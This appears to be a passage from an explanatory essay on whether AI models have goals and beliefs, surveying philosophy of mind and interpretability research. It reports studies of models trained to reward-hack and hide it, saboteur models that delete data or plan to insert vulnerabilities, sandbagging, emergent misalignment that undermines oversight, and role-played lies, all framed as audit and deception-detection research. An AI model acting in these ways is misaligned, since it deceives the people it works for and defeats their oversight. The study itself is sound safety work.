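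Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists. Researchers have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but they can inspect every part of a model. A representationalist can hope to learn from the internals whether representations guide a model's behaviour the way beliefs and desires should.

### A goal written in English

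Some AI systems have goals written in text that anyone can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with text files that record observations, plans and aims. In a 2023 experiment, researchers put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's file included the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

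Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of desire, the agent wanted to hold a party. Its dispositions to act fit Stalnaker's definition. Interpretationists would find its many conversations hard to explain without attributing that desire to it. The sentence in the file has content and the right effects, so it seems to count as a desire on Fodor's theory too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for such agents the "language of thought is English". The case is less clear on Schwitzgebel's theory, which also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. If the agent has no experiences, it is at most a borderline case of wanting the party.

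The written sentence affects the agent only through the language model that reads it, even though people know what "Valentine's Day party" means. Kripke's sceptic could therefore reinterpret the sentence, like the instructions on the slate. It helps an observer predict what the agent will do as long as the model responds to English in the usual way, but whether the model will do so in a new case depends on its own dispositions or internals.

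According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Patrick Butlin holds a stricter view of desire, on which an agent must use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. The party planner reasoned about its aim, but the researchers had written it into the planner's file.

Most trained models have no file that lists their goals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes working out a model's attitudes from facts about its algorithm and perhaps its environment. His ideal tool is a "thought logging" system, which would produce a running list of the model's beliefs, desires and similar states, and could also record the internal mechanism responsible for each. For people, only a limited version of this exists, and it relies largely on behaviour. Chalmers is open to including attitudes that differ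 from human belief and desire, so his programme can proceed before philosophers agree on whether language models have minds.

A thought logger for the parcel robot would have to turn "RED is active and the wheels are turning left" into "the robot wants the parcel at the red door". Lewis set his interpreter the same task for Karl, and needed principles of charity and rationalisation to complete it. Chalmers's programme needs comparable principles, and a representationalist and an interpretationist might build loggers that list different attitudes for the same robot. If the list also depends on facts about the environment, the robot's internals alone don't determine it.

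### Belief, acceptance and behaviour in context

A tool that infers attitudes from a model's internals also has to distinguish similar attitudes. Friedman and Duede (2026) give the example of belief and acceptance in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. When waiting would be dangerous, a doctor may accept that a patient has an infection and treat it without believing that there is one. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts.

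Researchers often look for beliefs in a model by training a probe to distinguish true sentences from false ones. Friedman and Duede argue that such a probe could succeed whether the model believed the sentences or merely accepted them, since either state could affect what the model writes on many subjects. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see how the model responded.

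Friedman and Duede raise a similar doubt about intentions. When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, it may settle on "hat" as the last word in advance, while the alternative "cat" still influences the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to "hat" the way people are committed to their intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another available. Observing the model in a wider range of tasks might show which description fits.

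They propose starting with behaviour in many contexts and using it to decide what to look for inside. They borrow an example from neuroscience about fish that sense objects with electric fields. Scientists had studied how the fish responded to signals that covered a wide area. The scientists learned from watching the fish hunt that these signals came mostly from other fish and that prey produced narrower ones. Testing narrower signals led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

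The objection is strong against a probe tested in only one kind of situation, but weaker against causal interventions, which researchers can repeat while varying the evidence and the stakes. Behavioural evidence doesn't solve the problem of novel cases either. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model's behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and say that work on its internals is still worth doing.

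### Scoring a goal by its predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's test of predictive success into a numerical measure. They start with a utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does. The better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is trying to get a high score, the more goal-directed it is towards that function. For cheese-seeking, a mouse that wanders through a maze at random gets the lowest rating, and one that always takes the single best route to the cheese gets the highest.

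If researchers could choose any utility function, Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy description would give every system a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by allowing only utility functions that score something other than the system's actions, such as where the parcel ends up. But the measure can't distinguish a "red door" goal from a "nearest door" goal in corridors where the red door is the nearest. MacDermott and colleagues also hope to apply the measure to utility functions that take a network's activations as input, so that it would reflect more than behaviour.

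Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score describes how well a researcher's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one that is wandering. Scheffler's example of a cat waiting at an empty mousehole raised the same problem for older theories of goals.

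It is also unclear how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Competition makes the goal even harder to identify. If two mice want the same piece, one that walks away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and calculating what each expects of the other soon becomes impractical.

Not all of these examples show that goals depend on the observer. A researcher could swap the piece of cheese for another, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still went to the same place. The results would be facts about the mouse's dispositions, regardless of who observed them. The observer can choose which goal to attribute only where two goals would produce the same behaviour in every possible test, or where neither goal fits the mouse's behaviour well.

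Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about reading goals from a network's internals, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, but the result supports only the narrower conclusion that these classifiers couldn't find the goals in raw weights. Anyone who ran the networks on suitable examples could presumably tell the two groups apart.

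Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a study of mice whose brain activity tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task. They take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. So even if the parcel robot reliably found red doors, we might not find a state in it that stands for "red door". The robot might instead be guided by a state that tracks how close it is to finishing the delivery.

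## What searches for goals inside trained models have found

Even if nothing in the parcel robot stands for "red door", its engineers could try to decode how it represents the corridor, then check whether its movements would make sense if that representation were accurate. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a text grid showing the walls, the model's position and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal one step at a time.

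### An agent's map of its surroundings

The model usually moved well, although it did worse on larger grids and in mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference.

A useless key had more effect. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Runs in which the key opened a door could not have revealed this attraction, because the model had to fetch the key anyway.

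The researchers next trained a probe on the model's activations from just before it began to reason. The probe used the activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as containing a wall, the goal, the model or nothing. It was right about 70% of the time. The decoded maps were blurred and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the probe's best estimates of where the goal and the model were fell, on average, less than two steps from their true positions.

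Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did.

| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
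| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This partly answers the error problem, since it gives a reason to call a move a mistake about the layout, but it takes the goal for granted. The researchers had told the model where to go and calculated the best moves on the assumption that it was trying to get there. If they had been unsure of the goal too, they could have explained a strange move by either a wrong map or an attraction to keys.

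The figures are also weaker evidence than they look. At every size, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having to choose one square for the model and one for the goal, and the fit improved when they allowed several candidates for each. But allowing more maps makes any move more likely to fit one of them. Some wrong moves would also fit the decoded map by chance, so not all of the 57.9% reflects what the model represented.

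The researchers trained another decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations, using 3,000 runs for training and 300 others for testing. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% using those from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right in at most 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. The activations therefore predicted behaviour in new runs, though these used the same kinds of grid.

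It is less clear that the model used the states the probes had read. When the researchers altered a single layer's activations at the positions where the probes had found the map, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

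In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in its scoring, which researchers call reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. This was a harder test because the people examining the model did not know its goal. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

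Results from four teams can't show which kind of access mattered most, because auditors differ in skill and nobody can start the game again without knowing the answer. AI agents can start again as often as researchers like, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave them the same game in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internals found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers report that the interpretability tools and the search of training data were "key to winning". These rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other models, since the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents.

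One of their examples combines the two kinds of evidence. An agent used interpretability tools on a model and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent had not yet seen it do. The agent then tested the model, and the model's answers confirmed the suspicion.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether such tools help more generally. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion weights. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them had further training not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour.

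The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tools didn't examine the model's internals. The rate rose to 58.0% with a tool in which a helper model wrote many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. It was 53.2% with another tool that made the target write the user's side of a conversation. When the agent used this second tool on the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent find the flattery.

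Tools that used a model's internals helped with only some models. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. A method that altered activations to make the target more honest made results worse overall, because the target often admitted to faults it didn't have.

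The agent caused some of these failures. In one case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features, found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, and a better investigator might get more from the same tools.

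The two sets of results don't show that either examining a model's internals or talking to it is generally better. Interpretability and training data mattered in Marks and colleagues' game, while varied prompting did best on the 56 planted behaviours. In another audit that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, conversation and other external tests were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

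Behavioural tests can work well on a model that doesn't hide its aims. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to conceal it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations for each of the three and for each of two harmless models. A person given two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence of sabotage was hard to find among thousands of conversations that contained other odd behaviour.

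These saboteurs also did things their training examples had not shown them. Two had practised sabotage only on coding tasks, but they also gave worse answers to questions about Anthropic's work. Another, asked to continue a sentence that began "The next time I'm deployed", wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities. The researchers had removed the sabotage instruction, and the reasoning about how to carry it out, from that model's training examples. A goal of damaging Anthropic would explain why the behaviour spread, but so would a broad set of learned responses to anything connected with Anthropic, which is how a goal reductionist would describe it.

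All these audits compared the auditors' conclusions with something the researchers had planted. One of the 56 versions, for instance, "secretly wants" users to become attached to it, according to its description. The researchers checked that training had worked by measuring how this version behaved in conversation. An auditor who finds this behaviour has correctly identified a disposition, but that does not show that a want causes it.

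### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training could change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of its examples. They fine-tuned, or further trained, a finished language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance.

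When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The original examples were consistent with at least two lessons, "write insecure code" and "act like someone who would harm the user". Both lessons lead to the same answers to requests for code, but to different answers to a question about dictators. Similarly, "go to the red door" and "go to the nearest door" lead to different choices only when the nearest door is blue.

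Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched inside OpenAI's GPT-4o for what caused the misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen and tested them for causal effects by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activations or subtracting it.

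Wang and colleagues named the feature with the strongest effect "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. They suggest that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthened the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

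#### Did the feature predict anything new?

The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The test was only partly independent, because the researchers had found the feature by comparing some of the same models before and after fine-tuning.

They also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although these models still scored 0% on the test for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared in other models, for which 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activity was therefore an early sign of bad training data, but it did not correctly predict misbehavior in the models trained on 5% bad examples.

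A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks provides better evidence. It also scored 0% on the main test, yet the toxic persona feature was more active in it than before. In other tests, the model had become more deceptive and more likely to undermine human oversight. The feature was originally found in models trained on bad advice, so here it was a sign of trouble in a kind of training that hadn't been used to find it.

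Nadaf looked for a cause of emergent misalignment that was present before any fine-tuning. He had an open model with 14 billion weights read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. This difference was similar across four unrelated subjects, and Nadaf treated the shared part as a candidate cause.

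Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared pattern from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0%. Removing a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. A structure found before the model saw the fine-tuning examples therefore controlled how it would generalise from them.

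However, removing the pattern during training also kept the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to represent a reckless speaker. Removing the pattern after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The model also did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found with code. It gave misaligned answers slightly more often after training on code for a security course than after training on insecure code.

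Other results suggest that the effect is real but uneven. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models. Stopping fine-tuning earlier avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task.

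*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as an open question. The evidence for each explanation comes from a different combination of models, data and training methods, so researchers can't yet compare the explanations directly.

#### A character or a goal

The toxic persona feature comes closer than most findings to what a modest representationalist hopes for. It is a reusable part of the model that affects answers on many subjects and bears on behaviour the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. But it is not obviously a goal. Steering with it makes the model write like a comically evil character, and a character is a pattern of many responses rather than an aim at a particular outcome.

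The model's misbehaviour doesn't depend on this feature alone either. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, which came from a feature for sarcasm. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features weaken during fine-tuning, and strengthening them again can restore good behaviour. A goal reductionist could therefore say that fine-tuning changes the balance among several sets of learned habits. This is compatible with the steering results, since a set of habits can have a common cause.

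### Why a deception detector needs labelled cases

Anthropic now examines the internals of its new models when it assesses them. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview includes an analysis of the internal representations behind destructive actions. According to its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. A model with such representations has the information it would need to behave well only during tests, but finding them does not show that it would do so.

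These analyses concern what a model represents, but a deception detector would also have to identify what the model intends. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish something. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have such examples, because labelling one requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

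Their comparison with animals shows that a misleading act need not be intended to deceive. A stick insect's shape misleads predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may whine only because whining has got it outside before. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a belief about what the opponent will think. One could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by seeing whether it gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only a response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

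Role-play makes it harder to label a model's statements as deceptive. In one set of tests, researchers tell a model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents and that the president is asking about a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and expressionless face, as if it were writing a story. Writing a character's lies isn't the same as lying to the reader, so a detector trained on such examples might pick out fiction instead of deception.

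A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it said it was Qwen. They think it more likely that Gemini was honestly reporting a false belief than lying, because it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas a model playing the secret service agent almost always dropped the role when told that it could stop.

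#### Two unknowns at once

Smith and colleagues take a view of belief close to Dennett's, in which knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to work out the third. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar result about goals and planners. Examining a model's internals doesn't remove the difficulty if researchers need labels before they can interpret those internals.

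In a footnote, Smith and colleagues connect this with Quine's indeterminacy of translation. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may believe that it is in the bedroom, on a flat surface, or in a coat pocket, and there may be no fact about which of these they believe. This indeterminacy is mostly harmless, because "I left it at home" would be an honest answer in every case. It is more serious when a statement is a lie under one interpretation and sincere under another, as with Gemini's claim to be Qwen. Researchers can narrow the choice by changing the situation and testing how the model responds. If two interpretations still fitted equally well after every such test, there would be no correct label for a detector to learn.

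A detector could also fail if deceptive answers have nothing in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues give the example of Block's machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous list. Some of its replies might look like strategic lies, but it would store them the same way as the rest. Their more realistic example is a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. The program may have no feature for this kind of attack, because its search for good moves can produce each instance separately. An opponent could still learn to expect the attack by watching the program play.

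For current models, the clearest labels often come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, where it sometimes states that it intends to deceive. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR inferred a motive for a group of AI agents from their behaviour and written reasoning. But Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. A detector tested only against these labels might recognise written plans to deceive but miss a model that had learned not to write its plans down.
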